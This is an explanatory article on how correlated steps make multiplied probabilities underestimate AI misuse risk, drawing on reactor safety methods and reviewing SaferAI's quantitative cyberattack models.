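# Correlated steps in AI misuse risk estimates, and corrections from reactor safety

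## How an AI misuse scenario is divided into steps

An estimate of AI misuse risk is a numerical judgment of how likely people are to cause serious harm with the help of an AI system and how bad that harm would be. Analysts usually make it by dividing a harmful scenario into steps, giving each step a probability of success, and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, and all five must succeed before any harm occurs. If the outcomes of the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.2^5, which is 0.00032, or one in 3,125. If success at one step makes success at the next more likely, the chance is higher and can be much higher.

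Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method of dividing a scenario into steps to the Reactor Safety Study that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events. Regulators now want similar estimates for AI. Developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a term the code does not define. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modeling for advanced AI as still at an early stage compared with other safety-critical sectors.

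### Why analysts divide a scenario

Nobody can estimate how often the worst kinds of AI misuse occur by counting past cases because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, they have not happened. Biological attacks are the extreme case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes danger thresholds that all AI companies could share, puts the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Cyberattacks are better documented, in breach reports and databases of software flaws, though the databases typically omit any part that AI played. The smaller events within a scenario are easier to observe, or at least to test, and some, such as employees opening deceptive emails, happen every day.

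Narrow questions are also easier to answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, argues that a broad question forces an expert to weigh many factors at once, which makes the answer somewhat less accurate. Tests of AI models also tend to measure narrow skills, so a narrow step is easier to match with a test result.

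Third, developers can use the steps to set priorities. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises companies to map an attack's "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must take, and to find the steps that hold attackers back most. A developer can then concentrate on stopping its model from helping with those steps.

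Dividing a scenario into more steps has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues note that an expert who judges whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on known outcomes without listing every way in. If the expert is asked about particular techniques instead, the list will have gaps. Different experts may also picture different mechanisms, in which case their combined estimates may not describe a coherent attack. Each added step also multiplies the result by a number below one. If a 20% step is split into two equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of about 45% to leave the total unchanged. An estimator who gives each part 20% cuts the result fivefold without having learned anything. More steps also create more pairs that may be linked, from ten pairs with five steps to forty-five with ten.

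### The risk formula

The probability that all steps succeed is one factor in a larger calculation:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × harm per success

Murray and colleagues use these four factors. Anterola and colleagues merge the first two into a single factor, the volume of attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the same structure to catastrophic terrorism, using the terms attempt rate, success rate and severity. It grades changes in each factor with words such as "likely" rather than numbers.

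*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) models a cyber intrusion at a large company. A criminal group sends the company targeted deceptive emails, gets in, installs malware, moves through the network, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The model has six parts: how many groups would try this, how often each would try, three probabilities (getting in, creating and installing the malware, and achieving the objective), and the economic damage.

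In a made-up example, 50 groups each make two attempts a year, for a total of 100. If each attempt has a 0.00032 probability of success, as in the five-step chain from the opening, the expected number of successes is 0.032 a year, or about one every 31 years. At $10 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $320,000 a year. Expected harm is the product of these numbers, so if the probability is ten times too low, the $320,000 is also ten times too low.

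Analysts run the calculation without AI and then with it. The increase in an attacker's chances, speed or reach is called the uplift. In a pilot on the malware step alone, Murray and colleagues gave a small panel of cybersecurity experts a baseline chance of success of 25% for a criminal group working without a language model. The experts thought early-2025 models would raise this to 30–35%, and a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would raise it to 40–65%. The second model was hypothetical at the time, but Anterola and colleagues now treat Cybench as saturated, with top scores of about 93%.

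Company policies are rarely this explicit. They set thresholds at "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what qualifies.

### Marginal and conditional probabilities

The marginal probability of a step is its chance of success averaged over everything unknown, including whether the other steps succeed. The conditional probability is its chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Two steps are independent when these probabilities are equal, so learning the outcome of one does not change the estimate for the other.

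In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts by attackers of mixed skill, 20 would succeed at step one, and 20 would succeed at step two if all 100 could try it. Each step has a marginal probability of 20%. If the steps are independent, four of the 20 attempts that pass step one also pass step two. But if the attackers who pass step one are mostly the skilled ones, perhaps 12 of the 20 pass step two. The conditional probability of step two is then 60%, and 12 attempts in 100 pass both steps instead of four. The marginal probability of step two is still 20%, because only eight of the 80 attempts that failed at step one would have passed step two, which brings the total to 20.

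The difference matters for safeguards as well as for the total. Step two's marginal probability makes it look as serious an obstacle as step one, but it stops few of the attackers who reach it.

The chain rule of probability gives the correct calculation for any number of steps. For five steps, s1 to s5, it is:

P(all) = P(s1) × P(s2|s1) × P(s3|s1,s2) × P(s4|s1,s2,s3) × P(s5|s1,s2,s3,s4)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and is always true, whether the steps are independent, tightly linked or anything in between. So there is nothing wrong with multiplying. The error comes from putting marginal probabilities where conditional ones belong. The result of that substitution is the plain product:

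P(s1) × P(s2) × P(s3) × P(s4) × P(s5)

In the five-step example, each step has a marginal probability of 0.2, and multiplying the five together gives 0.00032. The marginal probabilities alone do not determine the true probability of the whole chain.

A political forecast illustrates the substitution. Before the 2016 Republican primaries, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to under 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance, while two remaining stages at 50% each would have implied 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), argued that Silver had probably imagined the later stages using his original beliefs about Trump, instead of the beliefs he would hold after watching Trump pass the earlier ones.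 Yudkowsky was guessing at Silver's reasoning, and one election is weak evidence about any forecast, but a candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought.

Analysts are most likely to use marginal probabilities by mistake when each step's estimate comes from a different source, such as a skills test for one step and a separate panel of experts for another. Incident records can instead provide conditional probabilities. For example, a security firm that counts how often intruders already inside a network reach the data is counting only people who have passed the earlier steps.

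Calling an estimate conditional does not help if the person who gave it was thinking of an average attacker. The estimator for step four, for example, needs to picture only attackers who got through the first three steps. Anterola and colleagues define each step of their cyber model as conditional on the earlier ones and correctly observe that this makes the product exact. They also state that the model neglects correlation between stages and does not fix the attacker's level of skill. They do fix it in their biological model, so the estimate for each stage already accounts for the competence that got the team through the previous one.

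### Required steps and alternative routes

Everything so far concerns steps that must all succeed. Scenarios also contain alternative routes, of which one is enough. An attacker might enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

If an attacker has two independent routes through a stage, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 36%. With five such routes it is 67%, whereas the chance of completing five independent required steps at 20% each is 0.032%. Confusing alternative routes with required steps can therefore distort an estimate as much as any mistake about independence. Anterola and colleagues warn that assigning a single small probability to a stage that an attacker could pass in several ways makes the whole chain look harder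 than it is. Sometimes an attacker must commit to one route and give up the rest. Murray and colleagues treat this case separately because the unused routes then add nothing to the chance of success.

Positive dependence makes the plain product too low when the steps are all required, but it makes the formula above too high when they are alternative routes. If the two steps in the example of 100 attempts were independent alternative routes, 36 attempts would succeed by at least one route. If 12 attempts succeeded by both routes, the overlap would reduce that total to 28, with the other 16 succeeding by exactly one route. The five-step example contains only required steps.

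Some analysts avoid multiplication. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing attacks on AI agents, grades likelihoods in levels such as low, moderate and high. Each objective that the attacker must achieve gets the grade of the attacker's most likely route to it, and the whole scenario gets the grade of its hardest objective. For the five-step example, this rule would give 0.2 instead of 0.00032. An extra step lowers the estimate only if it is harder than all the others, so the rule overestimates the likelihood unless everyone who clears the hardest step also clears the rest.

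### Two suspected shared causes

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume the steps are independent. They call this assumption "rarely justified" because a language model's capabilities tend to rise together. A model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection, so a jump in general capability could improve an attacker's chances at several steps at once.

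If analysts know how large the jump is, they can adjust the probability of every step to account for it. This is harder when they don't know its size, because an attacker's success at the first step is then evidence that the jump was large and that the attacker is more likely to succeed at the other four.

The second suspected cause is the use of one model at every step. This could link the steps even if AI progress stopped, since they would share the model's strengths, weaknesses and safeguards. An attacker who gets around the safeguards at step one may be able to do the same at step five, and a gap in the model's knowledge could cause the attacker to fail at several steps.

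Attackers use AI at many kinds of step. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic classified these users' actions using ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, and found 13,873 actions spanning all 14 of the catalog's broad tactics. These totals don't show whether any one user sought help with more than one step. However, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Chinese threat actor who used Claude across nearly all of the tactics. Using one model at many steps makes this kind of shared cause possible, but it doesn't establish that success at one step is correlated with success at the next.

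## What probability theory says about steps with a shared cause

### A hidden capability level

Suppose the attacker in the five-step example relies on an AI model, and nobody knows in advance how useful it will be. With probability 0.1 its capability is high, and each step succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise each step succeeds with probability 0.1333, or two in fifteen. At a given level of capability, the steps are independent. These numbers are hypothetical, and they keep the marginal probability of every step at 20%:

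0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1333 = 0.2

An analyst who looked at the steps one at a time would see no difference from the original example. But the chance that all five succeed is now:

0.1 × 0.8^5 + 0.9 × 0.1333^5 = 0.03277 + 0.00004 = 0.0328

This is about 100 times the plain product, 0.00032. Five independent steps would each need a probability of about 50% to give the same result.

To see where the factor of 100 comes from, imagine 10,000 attempts, of which 1,000 have high capability and 9,000 have low capability. At step one, 800 of the high-capability attempts and 1,200 of the others succeed, for the expected overall rate of 20%. High-capability attempts have now risen from 10% of the total to 40% of those remaining. At step two, 640 of the 800 and 160 of the 1,200 succeed, so the success rate among the remaining attempts is 40%. By the end, about 328 attempts have completed the chain, nearly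 all of them with high capability, compared with about three under the plain product.

| Step | Chance that capability is high, given the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds, given the earlier successes | Chance that all steps so far succeed | Plain product so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.400 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.667 | 0.0533 | 0.008 | 6.7 |
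| 4 | 96% | 0.773 | 0.0412 | 0.0016 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.795 | 0.0328 | 0.00032 | 103 |

The ratios also apply to a five-step chain in which capability affects only some of the steps and the others succeed with probability 0.2 regardless. The plain product is too low by a factor of 2 if capability affects two steps, and by a factor of 6.7 if it affects three.

In this example, success at one step is only evidence that capability is high, and does not make the next step easier. Real scenarios can contain both kinds of link. Perrier (2025) observes in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* that one stage of a process can directly affect later stages, and that an outside factor can affect several at once.

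The high-capability case accounts for 99.9% of the total of 0.0328. The result depends mostly on two numbers that a list of marginal probabilities doesn't include: the chance that capability is high, and the attacker's chance of success at each step when it is. Halving the first to 5%, while keeping every marginal at 20%, roughly halves the result, to 0.0165. Lowering the second from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the result much further, to 0.0012, which is only 3.7 times the plain product of the marginals.

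If a test revealed the capability level, this source of dependence would disappear. An analyst could then find the chance of completing the chain by multiplying the step probabilities for that level. The result would be 0.33 at the high level or 0.00004 at the low level, and the plain product of 0.00032 is wrong for both.

### Why conditional probabilities need no further correction

Multiplying the conditional probabilities in the table gives the right answer:

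0.2 × 0.4 × 0.667 × 0.773 × 0.795 = 0.0328

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that multiplying conditional probabilities properly accounts for dependence. An analyst who does this and then raises the result a hundredfold "for correlation" counts the dependence twice. The mistake is easy to spot in this example because it produces a probability of about 3.3, but with smaller numbers the result could look reasonable.

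Estimates that account for some shared causes but not others make it harder to tell whether a correction is needed. The biological model of Anterola and colleagues fixes the attacking team's level of skill, so a further correction for skill would count skill twice. But if the experts pictured an AI model of average capability at every stage, uncertainty about its capability could still make the stages dependent. An analyst needs to know what each expert took as given before applying any dependence correction.

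The figure of 0.795 is correct for a step that follows four successes, but an analyst who reused it for the first step of another chain would start that chain's estimate almost four times too high.

### When the plain product is certain to be too low

The hundredfold gap depends on the numbers in the example, but its direction follows from a general result. Suppose that a single factor c, such as the capability of a model, affects all the steps. Let p1(c) be the chance that step one succeeds at level c, p2(c) the chance for step two, and so on. Two conditions are needed:

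- A higher c never lowers the chance of success at any step.
- At any given level of c, the steps are independent.

Writing E for the average over all possible levels of c, the true probability and the plain product for the first two steps are:

true probability = E[p1(c) × p2(c)]

plain product = E[p1(c)] × E[p2(c)]

To compare them, draw two levels, c and d, independently from the same distribution. If c is the higher level, both p1 and p2 are at least as large at c as at d. If d is the higher level, both are at least as large at d. Either way the two differences below never have opposite signs, so their product cannot be negative:

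[p1(c) − p1(d)] × [p2(c) − p2(d)] ≥ 0

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging over all pairs of levels gives:

2 × E[p1(c) × p2(c)] − 2 × E[p1(c)] × E[p2(c)] ≥ 0

So the true probability is at least as high as the plain product. The same argument covers a third step, because p1(c) × p2(c) also never falls as c rises and can be treated as a single function. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of steps. This result is called Chebyshev's association inequality.

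Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), who were studying the reliability of systems with repairable parts at Boeing's research laboratories, extended the idea to several factors at once in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. They call a set of random quantities "associated" if the covariance of S and T is zero or more for any two functions S and T of the set that never fall when one of the quantities rises. The covariance is E[S × T] − E[S] × E[T], which is positive when S and T tend to be high together.

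They prove that independent quantities are associated, and that functions which never fall as those quantities rise are associated too. So for yes-or-no outcomes of this kind, the chance that all succeed is at least the product of their separate chances. The result applies to an AI misuse scenario if each step's outcome depends on the shared factors and on luck specific to that step, and an increase in either never turns a success into a failure. The shared factors could include the model's capability, the attacker's skill and the attacker's budget, provided that these are independent or themselves associated. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) gave the fuller theory the next year. It shows that association is preserved in limits, so the result also covers factors with infinitely many levels.

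The first condition can fail in practice. For example, a developer might put stricter safeguards on its more capable models. Suppose high capability raises the chance of success at step one to 0.8, as before, but the safeguards lower the chance at step two to 0.05. Step two's marginal probability stays at 0.2 if its chance at low capability is 0.2167. The chance that both steps succeed is then 0.03, below the plain product of 0.04. A shared cause makes the plain product too low only if it changes both steps' chances in the same direction.

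### The widest possible range

An analyst who knows the marginal probabilities but nothing about dependence can still limit the chance that every step succeeds to a range. The limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935. The upper bound is the smallest of the marginal probabilities, since a chain cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. The lower bound is the sum of the marginals minus the number of steps, plus one, or zero if that is negative.

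If five steps each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is between 0 and 0.2. It is 0.2 if the same 20 attempts in every 100 succeed at every step, and 0 if no attempt succeeds at all five. If the conditions for the association inequality hold, the lower bound rises to the plain product, 0.00032. The upper bound is still 625 times the lower bound, and the hidden-capability example, at 0.0328, is well inside that range.

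The range is much narrower for chains with one hard step. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fifth has a 2% chance, the plain product is 0.0131 and the upper bound is 0.02, so even complete dependence would raise the estimate by only about half. The plain product can be most inaccurate when a chain has many steps of moderate difficulty.

*MATRA* effectively uses the upper bound, because it grades a scenario by its hardest objective. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews such bounds, along with methods for analysts who know something about the dependence.

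Knowing the correlation between each pair of steps narrows the range of possible probabilities for the whole chain but doesn't determine a single value. In the hidden-capability example, the correlation between any two steps is 0.25, which many people would consider modest. Suppose instead that capability is equally likely to be at either of two levels, and that each step succeeds with probability 0.4 at the higher level and never at the lower one. The marginals are still 0.2 and every pair of steps still has a correlation of 0.25. But the chance of completing the chain is 0.5 × 0.4^5 = 0.0051, which is 16 times the plain product, compared with about 100 times in the hidden-capability example. Success at the first step shows that capability is at the higher level, so the conditional probability of success stays at 0.4 for every later step. An analyst who has only marginals and correlations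 must therefore assume some pattern of dependence, commonly by using a copula, a function that joins marginal distributions into a joint one.

### Shared uncertainty about a number

In the count of 10,000 attempts, capability varied from one attempt to the next, as it might if attackers used different models. About 3.3% of attempts would then succeed in the long run. If every attacker instead used the same model, with a capability that was fixed but unknown to the analyst, the long-run success rate would be either 33% or 0.004%, depending on that capability.

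The analyst's probability of success for a single attempt is 0.0328 in both situations, so the expected number of successes in a year with 100 attempts is 3.3 in both. The likely outcomes for the year are very different, though. If all the attempts share one level of capability, there is a 10% chance of about 33 successes and about a 90% chance of none.

Paté-Cornell uses dice to separate randomness from uncertainty about a probability. With a balanced die, the probability of each face is known and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain. If the die may be unbalanced, those probabilities are uncertain too. One throw still doesn't influence the next, but several sixes in a row would give an observer good reason to expect another.

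Reactor analysts face this problem when they estimate the failure rate of a type of pump from one set of data and use it for every pump of that type. If the true rate is higher than the estimate, it is higher for all of them. Analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, which George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described in 1981. It can raise the estimated probability that several pumps fail together, even if the pumps fail independently once the rate is known.

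The arithmetic for two steps is short. If both have the same uncertain probability X, the chance that both succeed is X², and the analyst needs the average of X² over the possible values of X. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, uses a standard identity to show why that average is higher than the square of the mean:

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X)

Var(X) is the variance of X, a measure of how uncertain X is. In the hidden-capability example, it is 0.04. Adding this to the plain product for two steps, also 0.04, gives the 0.08 in the table.

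Reactor analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. They usually state the width as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. An error factor of 10 means that the analyst is 90% sure that the true value lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. For two events that share one lognormal value:

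E[X²] ÷ E[X]² = e^(σ²), where σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

With an error factor of 10, σ is about 1.4 and the ratio is about 7.1. If each event has a mean probability of one in a thousand, the chance of both is about seven in a million instead of one in a million. With three events, the exponent is 3σ² and the ratio is nearly 360.

Collier and Reistle (2024) checked the effect by simulation at NASA in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*. In each of 20,000 runs, they gave two events the same probability, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. The average chance of both events was 0.026, compared with 0.010 from multiplying the means. They note that the gap disappears when the two values are drawn separately.

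These ratios don't apply directly to the five-step example, because a lognormal value has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed one. For two steps with a mean of 0.2 and an error factor of 10, the formula gives a joint probability of 0.28, higher than the Fréchet upper bound of 0.2. Cutting off the values above one lowers the mean. When Collier and Reistle did this to a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and an error factor of 5, the mean fell to 0.33. Steps with substantial probabilities need a distribution that stays between zero and one from the start.

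In studies of whole reactors, the effect is often small. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts the increase in the estimated frequency of core damage below 10% in several plant models. But it warns that the effect can be significant for particular accidents, such as those in which several valves rupture together. Many combinations of failures can cause core damage, and most of them may not include two events whose probabilities were estimated from the same data. For pairs with an error factor of 10, EPRI calculates that the total rises by less than 10% only if such pairs contribute less than about 2% of the risk.

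An AI misuse estimate built on a single chain of steps has no other combinations of events to reduce the effect of correlation. If one panel of experts supplies the probability for every step and underestimates AI in general, all five probabilities are too low. The same is true if every probability comes from one benchmark that is a poor guide to real attacks.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns analysts in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty not to confuse the effect of shared uncertainty with common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a maintenance error, disables several components. Reactor analysts often represent common-cause failure with a number called the beta factor. Correcting for one problem doesn't correct for the other, so the NRC wants analysts to model both. For shared uncertainty, it tells them to group the events whose probabilities come from the same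 data. In each run of a simulation, they draw one value for the whole group instead of a separate value for each event.

Analysts who leave out the shared uncertainty may also drop a scenario from the analysis. To keep their models manageable, reactor analysts discard combinations of failures whose calculated frequency is below a cutoff. The NRC cautions that they may wrongly discard some if they ignore the correlation. An AI developer that dropped every scenario with a probability below 0.001 would drop the five-step chain if it left out the shared uncertainty and calculated 0.00032, but would keep it at 0.0328.

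### When multiplication gives too high a risk

A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes. For five routes at 20% each, the independent answer was 0.67. With the hidden capability level, the chance that all five fail is:

0.1 × 0.2^5 + 0.9 × 0.8667^5 = 0.44

The chance that at least one works is therefore 0.56. When capability is low, the routes tend to fail together, so having several helps the attacker less. Esary and colleagues prove more generally that for associated yes-or-no outcomes, the chance that all fail is at least the product of their separate chances of failure. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chance by about a fifth here, a much smaller error than for five required steps, where it understated the chance by a factor of a hundred.

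Many scenarios combine the two, with several required stages and more than one route through each. The net effect then depends on the layout:

- With five required stages and two routes through each, the independent answer is 0.006 and the shared-cause answer is 0.082, almost 14 times higher.
- With two required stages and five routes through each, the independent answer is 0.45 and the shared-cause answer is lower, at 0.33.

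Success at one step can also make the next step harder. An intruder who gets into a network may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then change passwords and watch more closely. If each later step in the five-step chain had only a 10% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing the chain would be 0.2 × 0.1^4, or 0.00002. The plain product would be 16 times too high. An analyst who measures each step separately could easily miss this, since a skills test normally has no defender who remembers the previous step.

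Limited time and money produce negative dependence too, because what the attacker spends on one step is unavailable for the others. Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, show that a strong form of negative dependence arises in sampling without replacement. If someone draws five tickets without replacement from a box of 25, five of which win, each draw has a 20% chance of winning, averaged over the outcomes of the other draws. The chance that all five win is one in 53,130, about 17 times lower than the plain product of the five chances, because each winning ticket drawn leaves fewer in the box. A fixed budget has a similar effect on an attacker. In the extreme case, an attacker with enough time and money for any four of the steps but not all five has no chance of completing the chain.

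An attack can involve both positive and negative dependence. Suppose that capability is hidden, as before, and that an alarm at step one halves the chance of success at each of the four later steps. The chance of completing all five steps falls by a factor of 16, from 0.0328 to 0.0021. This is still more than six times the 0.00032 that an analyst would get by testing each step without an alarm and multiplying the success rates.

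### Attempts, success rates and uplift

The risk formula also multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds. Using averages for both is safe only if they are uncorrelated. If N is the number of attempts in a year and q is the chance that an attempt completes the chain, then:

E[N × q] = E[N] × E[q] + Cov(N, q)

A more capable model might attract more attackers as well as helping each of them, which would make the covariance positive. In the made-up example with 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, suppose there are 400 attempts if capability is high and about 67 if it is low, which keeps the average at 100. Multiplying that average by the average probability of success, 0.0328, gives 3.3 successes a year. The correct figure is 13.1, because there are more attempts when each is more likely to succeed. Expected annual damage rises from $33 million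 to $131 million. The original calculation, which assumed independence throughout, gave $320,000.

The covariance can also be negative, for example if AI mostly attracts novices. Suppose a skilled group makes 10 attempts a year with a 30% chance of success each, and a novice group makes 190 attempts with a 1% chance each. The expected number of successes is 3 for the skilled group and 1.9 for the novices, or 4.9 in total. An analyst who multiplied the 200 attempts by the average of the two success rates, 15.5%, would predict 31.

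Estimates of uplift must also account for dependence, because AI can change the dependence between steps as well as their marginal probabilities. Perrier makes a similar point about automation in business processes. Suppose that each of the five steps has a 15% chance of success without AI and a 20% chance with it. If the steps are independent in both cases, AI makes a completed chain about four times as likely. If the steps are independent without AI but all depend on the hidden capability level with it, AI makes a completed chain about 430 times as likely. The second figure is probably too high, since an attacker's own skill can link the steps without AI. An analyst who corrects only the AI case for dependence would then attribute to AI a correlation that already existed.

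## How expert-built models of AI misuse treat dependence

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published nine numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and explained how it handled dependence between steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes scenarios that range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's hackers. Each scenario fixes the type of attacker, the type of target and the method of attack. The models use the four-factor risk formula to calculate expected economic damage per year.

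### How the nine cyber models work

The steps come from the broad tactics in ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods. The team kept a tactic as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. It sometimes assigned a 100% chance of success to preparatory tactics, such as gathering information about the target, because an attacker who fails at them never launches an attempt. It left evading defenses out of some models because an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the chances of success at other steps.

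For each factor, the team first set a baseline without AI, using incident data, case studies and an expert's review. Experts then estimated the factor with AI. They supposed that a given task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, was the hardest an AI model could solve, and judged how attackers with unrestricted access to that model would do. They repeated this for five tasks of rising difficulty to link benchmark scores to probabilities. The benchmarks were Cybench, the set of hacking exercises used in SaferAI's earlier pilot, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

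Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. With ten factors and five tasks, the full exercise called for 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

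A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. In each run, it draws one value for each factor from the range an expert gave, then multiplies the values to estimate annual damage. The spread of results across thousands of runs reflects the experts' uncertainty.

### What the models assume about dependence

The calculation starts from the chain rule, so in principle it allows for any dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues then simplify it by asking experts for each step's probability given success at the previous step alone. They argue that this leaves the total unchanged because failure at any step ends the attack. The argument holds if experts take "success at the previous step" to mean that the attack has succeeded at every step so far, but not if they take the phrase literally.

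In the five-step example with a hidden capability level, success at any one step raises the chance of success at any other from 0.2 to 0.4. An expert who considered only the previous step would therefore answer 0.4 four times, giving an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.4^4, or 0.0051. That is 16 times the plain product but less than a sixth of the correct answer, 0.0328. Experts might read the question this literally, because the order in which the models list the steps need not match the order in which an attacker takes them.

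The order of the steps also affects which ones look difficult. All five steps in the example are identical, yet their conditional probabilities run from 0.2 for the first to 0.795 for the last. A defender who ranked them by conditional probability would conclude that the first step was the main obstacle, but would pick the last step if the list were reversed.

The main shared cause in these models is the benchmark score. SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables whose probabilities depend on it. Arrows run from the scores to the steps, the number of actors and the other factors, so a higher score can raise several of them together. In the five-step example, if the capability level could be inferred exactly from the score, the steps would be independent once the score was known.

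Real scores are less informative than that. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, for example, and Murray and colleagues list this gap among their risk models' limitations. Suppose an AI model with a high score has an even chance of being highly capable in real attacks. Each step then has a marginal probability of 0.467, and multiplying the five together gives 0.022. The correct figure is 0.164, more than seven times higher. Holding the score fixed removes only the dependence that the score explains, so the rest has to be captured in the experts' conditional answers.

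Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. This causes no problem in the published results, which set both scores together, either to those of the best AI systems in October 2025 or to those of a system that can solve every task. The second setting is no longer hypothetical for Cybench. But the method also lets an analyst enter a range of possible scores. If three steps in the example depended on one benchmark and two on the other, and the analyst drew the two scores separately, the total would be 0.0533 × 0.08, or 0.0043, which is nearly eight times too low.

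Safeguards are another possible shared cause, but the models leave them out by assuming that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance of getting such access. Applying this chance once to the whole attack makes sense if an attacker who gets around the safeguards at one step can do so at every step. If the chance is 50%, applying it once halves the result, while applying it separately to each of five steps cuts the result 32-fold.

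Each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert, which preserves differences in the experts' general outlook. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 30% chance and another gives each 10%. Averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 0.00032. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging gives 0.00122, almost four times as much. The rule resembles the NRC's instruction to draw one value for all the reactor components whose failure rates come from the same data.

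The rule does not account for a single expert's own uncertainty. If an expert thinks the chance is either 30% at every step or 10% at every step, but can't tell which, the correct average is again 0.00122. The simulation draws that expert's values for each step separately, which brings the average back to 0.00032. The rule also doesn't correct errors that all the experts share.

The simulated experts may have made errors of this kind. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 37 times too low, and Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' increases in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'. In the espionage scenario, the simulated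 experts put all four factors below the baseline when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. They mentioned friction from unreliable tools in their written reasons, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. That habit by itself lowers an average that depends on a long upper tail, so it moved several factors in the same direction.

Some parts of the models assume that events are independent. ATT&CK divides tactics into more specific techniques. When a step needs several techniques, the models multiply their separate probabilities. When any one of several techniques is enough, the models calculate the chance that at least one succeeds, again assuming independence. If a shared cause made the techniques tend to succeed or fail together, the first estimate would be too low and the second too high.

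In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe two ways to model shared causes. If the analyst can identify the cause, such as the attacker's skill, they can add it to the network as a "common parent" with arrows to all the steps it affects. Otherwise, the analyst can use a copula to impose a correlation. For simplicity, the cyber models use neither method, apart from the benchmark scores. Each scenario fixes the type of attacker, which removes the difference between amateurs and state hackers, though skill still varies within a type. The team also left out the covariance between the number of actors and the chance of success, while noting that better chances would probably attract more actors. The cyber models still include part of that covariance because a higher benchmark score can raise both.

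### When the quality of early work affects later steps

Every step in the SaferAI models either succeeds or fails, although real steps can succeed well or badly. Murray and colleagues give the example of an intruder who gets into a network but leaves identifying traces. The traces don't stop the attack, but they may make it harder for the intruder to stay hidden later. Even preparation that always succeeds can be done well or badly, and the models can reflect its quality only through the probabilities of later steps.

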